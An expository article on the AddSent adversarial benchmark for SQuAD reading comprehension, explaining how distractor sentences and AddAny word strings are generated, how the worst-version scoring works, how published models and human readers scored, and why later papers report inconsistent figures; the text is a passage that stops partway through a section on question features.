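# The AddSent benchmark for reading comprehension, and what models learn when trained on its distractors

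## Background: answering questions from a paragraph

AddSent is a test for computer systems that answer questions about a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017) introduced it in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* for systems that already scored well on a standard dataset. The test adds one sentence to the paragraph, called a distractor, that looks relevant to the question but does not answer it. The question and its correct answer stay the same, so a person who has understood the paragraph should answer as before. The average score of the sixteen published systems that Jia and Liang tested fell by about half.

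### The SQuAD task

AddSent's paragraphs and questions come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. SQuAD tests extractive question answering, in which a system answers a question by selecting a span, or unbroken run of words, from a given paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 in English Wikipedia that ranked highest by a measure of how other articles link to them. They split the articles into 23,215 paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers in the text, which produced 107,785 questions. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the paragraph. For each question reserved for development or testing, other workers marked at least two more answers, so the scoring allows for some variation.

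The dataset's website, now named after a later version, *SQuAD2.0*, includes the question "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?" The paragraph is about Huguenots (French Protestants) who settled at the Cape of Good Hope, and it mentions six different years between 1652 and 1700. Its last sentence includes the words "quite a few arrived as late as 1700; thereafter, the numbers declined". All three recorded answers are "1700".

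In version 1.1 of SQuAD, the version that AddSent alters, the paragraph always contains the answer. A system therefore never has to decline a question, and the usual designs give it no means of doing so. (Version 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that their paragraphs do not answer.)

### How a system picks a span

The system receives the paragraph and the question, with no list of answer choices. An average SQuAD paragraph has about 150 words and punctuation marks, so it contains over 11,000 possible spans. To avoid scoring each span separately, most systems give every word two scores, one for how well it would serve as the first word of the answer and one for the last.

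Call the start score of word $i$ $s_i$ and the end score of word $j$ $e_j$. A function named softmax turns the start scores into probabilities that add up to one over the whole paragraph:

$$p^{\text{start}}_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

The end scores go through the same function. The system then returns the span from $i$ to $j$, with $i \le j$, for which $p^{\text{start}}_i \times p^{\text{end}}_j$ is largest. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) sets out this rule for the model BiDAF. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the rule as the largest sum $s_i + e_j$, which selects the same span because the two denominators do not change from span to span within a paragraph.

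Suppose a model gives the word "1700" a start probability of 0.6 and an end probability of 0.9, and gives the first "as" in "as late as 1700" a start probability of 0.3. The span "1700" then scores 0.54 and "as late as 1700" scores 0.27, so the model returns "1700". If the two start probabilities were swapped, it would return the longer phrase.

Because the probabilities have a fixed total, a distractor sentence with plausible starting and ending words takes probability away from the correct span. The model also picks the most probable span in the paragraph, even if that span doesn't meet any absolute standard for an answer.

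Training adjusts the model to make the annotated first and last words of the answer more probable. The loss for one question is $-\log p^{\text{start}} - \log p^{\text{end}}$, taken at the correct positions. It depends only on these probabilities, so the model can reduce it by using any regularity in the data that predicts those positions.

### Exact match and F1

Two scores compare the returned span with the correct answers. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, hosts, first normalises both texts: it puts them in lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions that are then identical to one of the correct answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the correct answer, recall is the share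 of the correct answer's words that occur in the prediction, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the correct answer is "1700" and the model predicts "as late as 1700", one of the four predicted words is correct, so precision is 1/4. The prediction contains the whole correct answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4, or 40 on the usual scale from 0 to 100, while the exact match score is 0. The prediction "1689" would score 0 on both. When a question has several correct answers, the script keeps the best score among them, then averages over all questions.

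F1 thus gives partial credit to most answers that start or stop in the wrong place, but usually little or none to answers from the wrong part of the paragraph. This suits a test in which the wrong answer sits in a different sentence. Some boundary errors still get no credit. Seo and colleagues list a question about the year in which the chemist John Mayow died, to which their model returned "1641-1679" instead of "1679". The script treats the pair of dates as a single word, so the answer scores zero. Boundary errors account for much of the gap between exact match and F1. In a sample of 50 BiDAF predictions that failed exact match, half had only started or stopped in the wrong place.

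People also lose points when their answers differ only in inessential words. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by scoring one crowdworker's answer against the others, and found that most mismatches were of this kind, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A human F1 somewhat below 100 is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstood the text.

### The systems, and the scores in 2017

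BiDAF (2016) is a neural network that processes the text word by word in both directions and relates the paragraph to the question using attention, a learned weighting of words against one another. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) presented Match-LSTM, which steps through the paragraph and matches each word against a weighted version of the question. Pretrained encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text and are then fine-tuned on questions and answers. Large language models, the most recent kind, usually generate the wording of an answer themselves and are not limited to spans.

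The first three all use the start-and-end method. Wang and Jiang also tried a version of their model that picked the answer's words one at a time, which reached an F1 of 68.2 on the development questions, against 71.2 for the version that predicted only the two ends. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) simplified the method. During pretraining, BERT learns to fill in hidden words, and it produces a vector for each word that reflects the text on both sides. For SQuAD, fine-tuning adds only two vectors, one for starts and one for ends. A word's start score is the dot product of its vector with the start vector.

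Scores rose quickly. The first serious baseline, the logistic regression of Rajpurkar and colleagues, had an F1 of 51.0 on the test set. By December 2016, a single BiDAF model scored 77.3, and an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several separately trained copies, scored 81.1. When Jia and Liang wrote in 2017, the best system scored 84.7 and humans scored 91.2. Taken at face value, those figures put machines within seven points of human reading comprehension, and AddSent was meant to check that interpretation. In 2018, Devlin and colleagues reported 93.2 for BERT, above the human score.

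### Word matching as a surface cue

A model can get a high F1 without understanding the paragraph by relying on surface cues, which are features that predict the right output in a dataset without being part of the task. The most important cue here is shared wording, because SQuAD questions often reuse words from the sentence that answers them, even though the crowdworkers were instructed to use their own words.

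The Huguenot question is a fair example. If we ignore grammatical words and endings, the paragraph's last sentence shares three words with the question ("Huguenot", "number" and "declined"), and no other sentence shares more than one. The last sentence contains three years, and "1700" is the nearest to "declined". A procedure that looks for a year close to the question's words gets the right answer without working out what "thereafter" refers to.

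In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) found that for 76.3% of questions in the SQuAD development set, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question, although paragraphs average about five sentences. BiDAF scored an F1 of 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. When the researchers deleted everything except the best-matching sentence, its F1 on the first group rose slightly, to 82.8, so the rest of the paragraph wasn't helping it answer those questions.

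Word overlap can identify the sentence that contains the answer, but not the exact span within it. A baseline from Rajpurkar and colleagues that relied on little besides word overlap reached an F1 of only about 20. The type of answer the question calls for narrows the choice further, since "when" calls for a date and "who" for a person. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) combined overlap and answer type into a heuristic: choose a span of the expected type that has many question words around it. A simple model built closely on this heuristic, with no representation of word order in the surrounding text, reached 56.2 on the development set, ahead of the logistic regression with its 180 million features.

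The same researchers then built a somewhat stronger network, FastQA, and added its parts one by one. The largest gain, from 58.2 to 71.8 F1, came from marking each paragraph word that also occurs in the question. Some of this gain probably came from giving the network information about the question before it processed the paragraph, rather than from word matching, since without the mark it had no such information until afterward. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test set, level with BiDAF.

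Weissenborn and colleagues inspected 50 of FastQA's correct answers and judged that the heuristic covered 44 of them. This is weak evidence that FastQA relies on the heuristic, because a careful reader would give the same 44 answers. The errors are stronger evidence, since the researchers attributed about 35 of 55 wrong answers directly to plain application of the heuristic. In those cases, the heuristic led to a different span from the one the text supported, and the model chose the heuristic's span. In one error, FastQA was asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno and gave the date of the record high, which appears in the same sentence.

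Results on the ordinary test questions show that word matching would be enough for a large part of the score, but they don't show how much of the score depends on it. Sentences that answer a question generally share words with it, in SQuAD and elsewhere, and competent readers use this too. BiDAF also scores 66.4 on the questions where word overlap points to the wrong sentence, far more than overlap alone could earn. Measuring how much a model relies on matching requires paragraphs where the sentence with the most matching words doesn't contain the answer, and SQuAD has too few of them.

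### Adversarial evaluation and adversarial training

Adversarial evaluation manufactures such cases. It measures a model on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail while the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang define it by a small change to the ordinary average. Let $f$ be the model, $D$ the set of test examples, each with a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$, and let $v$ be the F1 score that the model earns on an example. Standard accuracy is

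$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v((p,q,a), f)$$

An adversary $A$ is a procedure that takes an example, and optionally the model as well, and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy puts the altered example in place of the original:

$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v(A(p,q,a,f), f)$$

Accuracy on altered examples is meaningful only if a human would still judge the stated answer correct for the altered paragraph and the altered example stays close to the original. Both conditions are easy to meet in image recognition, where this kind of testing became common, because a faint change to the pixels doesn't change what the picture shows. They are harder to meet with text, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jia and Liang made use of this by adding sentences that differ from a true answer in only a few words. They were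 testing for overstability, in which a model does not detect that a small change of wording has changed the meaning.

In adversarial training, a model is trained on altered inputs with the correct answers supplied, in the hope that it will handle similar inputs later. Unlike evaluation, this changes the model, so a test that caused errors before training may no longer do so afterward. A high adversarial score is evidence that a model can tell an answer from a lookalike if it has never seen the adversary's sentences, but if it was trained on thousands of them, the same score could also come from familiarity with how the adversary writes.

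The second possibility is hard to avoid for text. Standard adversarial training generates new altered inputs at every step that target the model's current weaknesses. Jia and Liang point out that this is practical for images, where fast methods exist, but infeasible where only slow adversaries are available. Their own adversary needs crowdworkers to correct its sentences, so for their training experiment they generated one uncorrected sentence per training example in advance. A model can lower its loss on this fixed set by learning anything the sentences have in common, including their position in the paragraph.

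## How AddSent builds and scores a test item

In the slides for a talk on their work, Jia and Liang add a distractor to the paragraph about the Huguenots: "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675." It shares four content words with the question ("number", "colonists", "declined" and "year"), one more than the sentence that contains the answer does. But it is about a different group of settlers, so it doesn't change the answer. An ensemble of BiDAF models answered "1675" instead of "1700".

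### From question to distractor

AddSent creates its distractors in four steps. Software does the first three, and crowdworkers do the last. Jia and Liang illustrate the procedure with a question about the American television network ABC: "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

Step 1 changes the question's meaning. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. It replaces names and numbers with nearby words in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. In the example, "domestic" becomes its antonym "foreign", and "ABC" becomes "NBC", a rival network with a similar vector. The new question is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds no word to change, it returns the original item without a distractor.

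The program replaces a word with the closest of its 100 nearest GloVe neighbours whose usual part of speech matches. If none matches, it takes the closest word anyway. GloVe neighbours make difficult distractors because a system that represents words with similar vectors receives nearly the same input for "NBC" as for "ABC". Jia and Liang examined 100 distractors that had led the BiDAF ensemble to a wrong answer. They found a changed name in 75, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17, and some had more than one of these.

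Step 2 supplies a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from the labels that Stanford's CoreNLP software assigns to words, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. If the correct answer is a person's name, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean". CoreNLP labelled the answer to the ABC question only as a proper noun, not as the name of a person, place or organisation, so the fake answer is "Central Park". The match in type can therefore be purely grammatical. Besides noticing the changed words, a reader can reject this distractor by knowing that a park doesn't distribute television programmes. Because each type has only one fake answer, the same few recur throughout the test, which becomes important once models train on such sentences.

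Step 3 turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. The rules apply to a parse of the question, which divides it into nested phrases. One rule turns a question made up of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". Here the noun phrase is "NBC division", so the output is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

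That sentence is grammatical, but others are not, because the rules do not cover every construction and the parser makes mistakes. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", step 3 produces "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881."

In step 4, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, independently correct the sentence. This gives up to five versions, such as "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" and another that begins with the date. Three other workers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer. Sometimes no version remains, and the question keeps its original paragraph.

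The human step takes most of the effort. According to Jia and Liang's instructions for their code, the software needs a little over two hours to produce uncorrected distractors for the whole SQuAD training set. Most of that time goes into finding neighbouring words and parsing the questions, and the final generation takes about seven minutes.

A language model can now write the distractors as well. *Power in Numbers* (2024) prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo with a few hand-written examples in the style of AddSent and had it write five distractors for every SQuAD question. Discarding any response that did not have exactly five sentences or that contained the correct answer left 64,280 training questions and 8,992 evaluation questions. These filters do not replace the crowdworkers' check. For example, "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution" would pass because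 it does not contain the correct answer, but it offers a second answer to the original question.

### When an item is valid

That sentence would spoil the item because a human could no longer tell which answer is right. AddSent changes nothing else in the item, so the added sentence alone determines whether the item meets the two conditions from the previous section: the stated answer must still be correct, and the item must stay close to the original. Jia and Liang call an added sentence compatible if it does not contradict the correct answer. They give no numerical measure of closeness, but one extra sentence is a small change to a paragraph of about five.

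Step 1 makes the distractor compatible with the passage. A statement about NBC and foreign distribution can be true alongside any fact about ABC and domestic distribution. This fails when the replacement means the same thing as the original word. Jia and Liang checked 100 distractors by hand and found one such case, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven of the 100 had small grammatical errors that did not obscure the meaning, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

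One failure in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. The rate among all distractors is probably lower, because this sample contained only distractors that had led to wrong answers. A system is more likely to choose a fake answer when the distractor really does answer the question, so the sample should overrepresent invalid items.

Jia and Liang decided against rewording the paragraph itself because automatic paraphrasing was not precise enough to preserve its meaning. In their talk, they added that rewording can only expose a system's mistake if the paragraph already contains a plausible wrong answer. An added sentence supplies one even when the original paragraph has none.

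Jia and Liang call their decision to put the distractor at the end of the paragraph "somewhat arbitrary". Putting it at the beginning would also leave the rest of the paragraph intact, but readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic. Putting it in the middle could break a reference between neighbouring sentences. The Tesla paragraph, for instance, mentions the uncles who paid for Tesla to go to Prague and then continues "Unfortunately, he arrived too late to enroll". If the distractor about Tadakatsu came between these sentences, "he" would seem to mean Tadakatsu. Putting the distractor at the end avoids this problem, but it also puts every distractor in the same place, a regularity that Jia and Liang later tested with a variant called AddSentMod.

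### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddSent runs the system under test on each approved version of the distractor and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. This takes at most five runs per question and uses only the system's answers, so it doesn't require access to the system's internals. AddOneSent needs no access to the system, because it appends one approved version at random and gives every system the same one.

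AddAny gives up grammar in exchange for a much wider choice of text. It appends ten words in any order, and finds them by local search, which means that it starts from a random string and improves it one word at a time:

1. Fill the ten positions with random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts.
2. Go through the positions in random order. At each one, try 20 random words from the list and every word of the question, and keep whichever lowers the system's expected F1 the most.
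3. Stop as soon as the system's top answer has an F1 of zero. Otherwise repeat step 2, for up to six rounds in total.
4. If three rounds have not been enough, add four new random strings and search from all five in parallel.

Expected F1 is the average F1 over all the answers the system could give, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{\hat a} P_f(\hat a \mid p+s,\, q)\; F_1(a, \hat a)$$

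Here $s$ is the added string, $p+s$ is the paragraph with the string at its end, and $\hat a$ ranges over the possible answers. The search uses expected F1 because a single word often doesn't change the top answer. Suppose a new word lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6. The system still returns that answer and scores 100, but its expected F1 has probably fallen, so the search keeps the word and continues from there.

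AddAny therefore needs the system's probabilities as well as its answers, and it has to run the system many times. For a question with ten different words, it tries up to 30 candidates at each of ten positions, or 300 runs per round. Three rounds with one string and three with five strings add up to 5,400 runs if the search never succeeds. AddAny still needs less access than attacks on image classifiers commonly use, since those often rely on gradients, which measure how the output changes with each part of the input.

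For the Tesla question, the slides by Jia and Liang show a search that began with "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". It ended with "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the BiDAF ensemble answered "medical". Much of the final string comes from the question. Jia and Liang created AddCommon to test whether a system would also go wrong without words taken from the question. It runs the same search but draws its candidates only from the list of common words. Its string for the same question was "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the predicted answer was "york hotel". AddCommon can still include a question word if it is common, such as "move".

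Nobody checks AddAny's strings before use. Jia and Liang argue that incoherent text cannot be evidence for a wrong answer, and they found no string that contradicted the correct answer among 100 AddAny failures of the BiDAF ensemble. The strings meet the closeness requirement less convincingly, because ordinary paragraphs don't end in incoherent text. AddAny is useful for finding how badly a system's output can go wrong, while AddSent tests the system on text that a person could plausibly have written.

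| Procedure | Text added | Human check | Access to the tested system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | The approved version with the worst result | Five editors, three reviewers | Answers, up to five runs per question |
| AddOneSent | One approved version at random | Five editors, three reviewers | None |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | None | Probabilities, up to thousands of runs per question |
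| AddCommon | Ten common words | None | Probabilities, up to thousands of runs per question |

### Scoring by the worst version

An AddSent score is the adversarial accuracy of the previous section with this particular adversary filled in. Write $S(p,q,a)$ for the set of approved distractors for an item, and $v$ for the F1 score of system $f$, as before. Then

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{AddSent}}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} \; \min_{s \in S(p,q,a)} v((p+s,\, q,\, a), f)$$

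If a question has no approved distractor, its term in the sum is the ordinary score $v((p,q,a), f)$. AddOneSent replaces the minimum with the score on one random member of $S$.

Suppose a question has four approved versions, and a system answers three correctly and one wrongly. Its AddSent score for the question is 0. Its AddOneSent score is 100 or 0, depending on which version is drawn, and 75 on average. AddSent gives full credit only if the system answers every approved version correctly, which becomes harder as the number of versions grows.

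The sixteen systems that Jia and Liang tested scored 7 to 13 F1 points lower on AddSent than on AddOneSent, with an average gap of about 10 points. Some of this gap comes from wordings that are hard for systems in general. A single BiDAF model scored 45.7 on AddOneSent and 34.3 on AddSent. On the versions that AddSent had selected against a Match-LSTM model, it scored 40.3, so nearly half of the 11-point difference remained.

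Selecting the worst version does not seem to change how AddSent scores relate to ordinary SQuAD scores. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran both AddSent and AddOneSent on over 100 systems and fitted a straight line to each set of results. Each additional point on the SQuAD test set corresponded to 1.51 more points on AddSent and 1.48 more on AddOneSent. AddOneSent is often more convenient because it gives similar information without running the model to select a version.

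It is also the better test for people. The systems in these experiments always give the same answer to the same input, so a wrong answer on one version is a repeatable fact about the system. People make occasional slips that have nothing to do with the text. If a reader errs 4% of the time, independently on each attempt, the probability of at least one error in five attempts is

$$1 - 0.96^5 \approx 0.185$$

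Suppose a reader has an independent 4% chance of error on each version of a question. Worst-case scoring over five versions would give this reader 81.5% instead of 96%, even if the distractors had no effect. With three versions, the score would be 88.5%. Jia and Liang make this point about their own human results, where F1 was 79.5 on AddSent but 89.2 on AddOneSent. The same applies to a language model that samples its words from a probability distribution, since it can also answer the same question differently on different attempts.

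### What the public files contain

Jia and Liang released their finished items, so other researchers can use the benchmark without hiring crowdworkers. The Hugging Face data card for *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD* lists 3,560 items under AddSent and 1,787 under AddOneSent, although Jia and Liang sampled only 1,000 questions. The files are larger because they contain original paragraphs as well as altered ones, and the AddSent file also has several versions of the same distractor.

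An item's identifier shows whether the item was altered. An unaltered item keeps its SQuAD identifier, while an altered one has a suffix for the annotator. In the data card's example, the suffix is "-high-conf-turk2". The question is on what day the Super Bowl took place, and the paragraph ends with "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th,1991."

The data card gives only the total number of items in each file, so the split between original and altered items is an inference. If each of the 1,000 sampled questions appears once in its original form, the AddOneSent file has 787 altered items and the AddSent file has 2,560. Then 213 questions would have no approved distractor, and the other 787 would have an average of 3.3 approved versions each. Counting the identifiers with and without a suffix would confirm or correct this split.

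Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, went through all 1,787 AddOneSent items and counted 728 as distracting and 1,059 as not distracting. Their count of distracting items is 59 lower than the 787 that subtraction gives. The two figures may reflect different criteria, since an altered paragraph need not be distracting in every sense, but they cannot both be the number of items with an added sentence.

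Hugging Face's documentation also describes the AddSent file in two ways. According to the loading script, AddSent chooses the sentence that most confuses the model, but according to the data card, it doesn't query any model. The data card is right about the file, which contains all the approved versions, and the loading script is right about the procedure that Jia and Liang defined. The selection happens during scoring, when someone runs a system on every version and keeps the worst result for each question. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, accordingly call the released examples "model-independent". The loading script returns each item separately, so a researcher who averages the results skips the selection.

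### Three different scores under one name

AddOneSent has no worst version to select, but the same answers can still produce three different scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has an F1 of 85 on unaltered items and 45 on altered ones. The calculation uses the split of 1,000 and 787.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | (1,000 × 85 + 787 × 45) / 1,787 | 67.4 |
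| Per question | (213 × 85 + 787 × 45) / 1,000 | 53.5 |
| Altered items only | 45 | 45.0 |

The per-question score follows Jia and Liang's definition, with one result for each of the 1,000 questions. The whole-file average is 14 points higher because it counts 787 questions twice, once with the distractor and once without. If there were 728 altered items instead of 787, the whole-file average would be 68.7 and the per-question score 55.9, so the uncertainty about the number of altered items matters much less than the choice of score.

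For the AddSent file, a plain average with the same two F1 scores would be 56.2. This number is harder to interpret because a question with five approved distractors counts six times while a question with none counts once, and because the average includes all the versions on which the system did well.

All three kinds of score appear in published work. *QANet* (2018) introduced another neural network for SQuAD and submitted it to a server for adversarial evaluation, which presumably used the official per-question method. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) also records a model's worst performance among the variants of each example.

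Chen and Tanrikulu, by contrast, report a score over the whole file of 1,787 AddOneSent items. Their small ELECTRA model scored 62.7 exact match overall, with 45.3 on the items with a distractor and 74.7 on the others. If those two rates also hold for the 787 questions with a distractor and the 213 without, the per-question score would be about 52. The model scored 78 on SQuAD, so the drop would be about 26 points instead of 15.

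A third example is harder to identify. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (Chen and Durrett, 2020) gives two F1 scores for the same BERT model on AddOneSent, 70.4 "overall" and 52.6 on adversarial samples alone. If 787 of the 1,000 questions have a distractor, the overall figure cannot be a per-question score, because even a perfect result on the other 213 would bring the average to only 62.7. The reported 70.4 is close to the whole-file average, which would be about 72 if BERT scored 87.8 on the unaltered items, as it did on ordinary SQuAD questions. By the same argument, the overall AddSent score of 61.8 is too high for a per-question score, because the model scored 39.2 on the altered samples and could have reached 52.2 at most.

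This affects comparisons between systems. BERT's per-question score would be about 60, again using 87.8 for questions without a distractor. That is about 14 points above the 45.7 that Jia and Liang reported for a single BiDAF model on AddOneSent, whereas BERT's 70.4 is 25 points above it. Chen and Durrett also list results from three earlier papers in the same column as their own. If those are per-question scores, the earlier systems look weaker in the table, relative to Chen and Durrett's, than they were.

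The official score also has a drawback, because about a fifth of the questions it covers have no distractor. Jia and Liang's average F1 of 36.4 for sixteen systems on AddSent includes these questions. If the systems scored their usual average of 75.4 on them, they averaged about 26 on the questions with a distractor. This estimate is rough, because the questions for which the procedure failed may be easier or harder than the rest. The altered-only score measures the effect of a distractor most directly, as long as it is compared with the score on the same questions in their original form.

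### Sampling error

All of these scores depend on which 1,000 questions Jia and Liang happened to draw. They used a sample because AddAny and AddCommon are slow, and judged that the effects were large enough for it not to matter. The standard error of a percentage $m$, written as a fraction, over $n$ independent questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

With $m = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval is about ±3.1 points. At $m = 0.36$, near the average AddSent score, it is ±3.0 points. The formula is exact for all-or-nothing scores such as exact match. For F1 it gives an upper limit, because partial credit makes scores vary less around the same average.

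A drop from 75 to 36 is far beyond sampling error, but many differences between systems are not. The single BiDAF model scored 34.3 on AddSent and the ensemble scored 34.2, which is no evidence that either is more robust. If two systems scored near 50 on separate samples of 1,000 questions, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Systems tested on AddSent answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so the true margin is usually smaller. Comparing their results question by question gives a better estimate of that margin than comparing two averages.

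The extra items in the public files don't make a whole-file average correspondingly more precise. Putting $n = 3{,}560$ into the formula gives a margin of only 1.6 points, but many of those items are rewordings of one distractor for one question, and a system that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong. An altered-only score on AddOneSent is based on 787 questions and has a margin of about 3.5 points. Even that margin is too narrow for text from other sources, because the whole SQuAD development set, from which the sample comes, covers just 48 Wikipedia articles.

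## What the distractors do to question-answering systems

Jia and Liang ran AddSent on sixteen published systems, using 1,000 random questions from the SQuAD development set. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every system lost at least 27 points. The table lists nine of the systems. For each question, the AddSent score is the system's lowest across the altered versions of the paragraph.

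| System | Original paragraphs | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BiDAF (ensemble) | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader (ensemble) | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| ReasoNet (single) | 78.2 | 50.3 | 39.4 |
| BiDAF (single) | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| Match-LSTM (ensemble) | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| Match-LSTM (single) | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
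| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

While developing AddSent, Jia and Liang tested it only on the four BiDAF and Match-LSTM systems. They then ran it on the other twelve systems to check that it was not tailored to those two designs. Scores fell by an average of 37 points for the twelve and 44 for the original four. Tuning may explain some of the seven-point difference, but most of the drop also occurred in systems that were not used to develop AddSent.

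Doing well on ordinary SQuAD questions did little to protect a system from the distractors. Dynamic Chunk Reader had the second-lowest F1 on the original paragraphs, 69.3, but scored 37.8 on AddSent, ahead of the BiDAF ensemble. Ensembles didn't help much either. Jia and Liang tested five designs both as single models and as ensembles, and the ensembles' F1 was higher by an average of 3.0 points on the original paragraphs but only 0.5 on AddSent. Combining several copies of a model corrects errors that the copies make independently, so the copies were probably misled by the same distractors.

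The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best, about six points ahead of the next system. Jia and Liang suggest that the reason is its self-alignment layer, which relates distant parts of the paragraph to one another. This may help the system collect all the evidence for the correct answer and so prefer it to the fake one. They didn't test this explanation, and later results give some reason to doubt it. Miller and colleagues tested a version of BiDAF with self-attention, which also relates the words of a paragraph to one another. It scored 36.4 on AddSent, compared with 35.8 for a BiDAF model without self-attention, although it was almost four points better on SQuAD. Adding a layer of this general kind to BiDAF was not enough to reproduce Mnemonic Reader's advantage.

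AddAny's ten-word strings were far more damaging. Jia and Liang ran it only on the BiDAF and Match-LSTM systems, and their average F1 fell to 6.7. The BiDAF ensemble, the best of the four on ordinary questions, fell to 2.7. AddCommon, which uses only common words, brought the average down to 46.1, so a system can lose about 30 points even when the distractor doesn't deliberately borrow words from the question.

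### Human readers on the same items

These drops would mean little if the distractors also misled people, so Jia and Liang showed each original and altered paragraph to three crowdworkers, who copied the answer out of the text. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three disagreed. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

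The 13-point drop on AddSent is mostly an effect of worst-version scoring, which penalises people for ordinary slips. The wrong answers themselves support this. Jia and Liang looked at the questions that people had answered correctly at first and wrongly on AddSent, and found that the wrong answer came from the distractor in only 27.3% of cases. That share of 13.1 points is about 3.6 points, close to the 3.4-point drop on AddOneSent. (The calculation is rough, because a drop in the average also reflects any questions that people got right only the second time.)

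The human scores also limit how many items can be invalid, because people would often choose a distractor that really answered the question. Even if invalid items caused the whole 3.4-point drop in human scores, they would explain only a small part of the 29 points that the sixteen systems lost on AddOneSent. In the manual check of 100 failures, only one distractor contradicted the correct answer.

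The human scores are a somewhat inflated standard for machines, because taking the majority answer of three people filters out many individual mistakes. One person working alone would probably score lower on both the original and the altered paragraphs.

### Where the wrong answers come from

To isolate the distractor's effect, Jia and Liang took the questions that a system had answered exactly right on the original paragraph. They called a question a success if the system was still right on AddSent and a failure if it was now wrong. Across their four main systems, the wrong answer came from the distractor in 96.6% of failures. If the extra sentence had merely disrupted how the systems processed the paragraph, more of the wrong answers should have come from the original text.

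Most of these answers were about as long as correct ones, but the single BiDAF model returned more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures. No correct answer in the development set is longer than that. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer separately, so it can place the start in the original text and the end in the distractor, and return everything in between. Match-LSTM has a similar structure, but a hand-written rule prevents it from giving very long answers.

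Two features of the questions helped predict which ones the systems would still get right. One was whether a question shared a sequence of four words with the original paragraph. This was true of 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures, so the odds of a success were about 2.7 times as high for questions with such a sequence.

Word matching would produce this result. When the question and the original text share a four-word sequence, they match unusually well. AddSent changes at least one word of the question to create the distractor, and if that word is in the sequence, only the original text still contains the whole sequence.

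The other feature was length. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures, so the odds of success were about 3.6 times as high for short questions as for longer ones. If AddSent replaces one content word in a question that has ten, the distractor still shares the other nine and may match the question better than the true answer sentence does. If the question has only two content words, the distractor shares only one. The number of unchanged words should matter much less to a reader who notices the changed one.

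Neither pattern proves that word matching is the cause. Short questions and questions with close wording may simply be easier, so the system started with more probability on the correct answer. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) looked more directly at which words mattered. It studied QANet using attribution, a method that estimates how much each question word contributed to the system's output.

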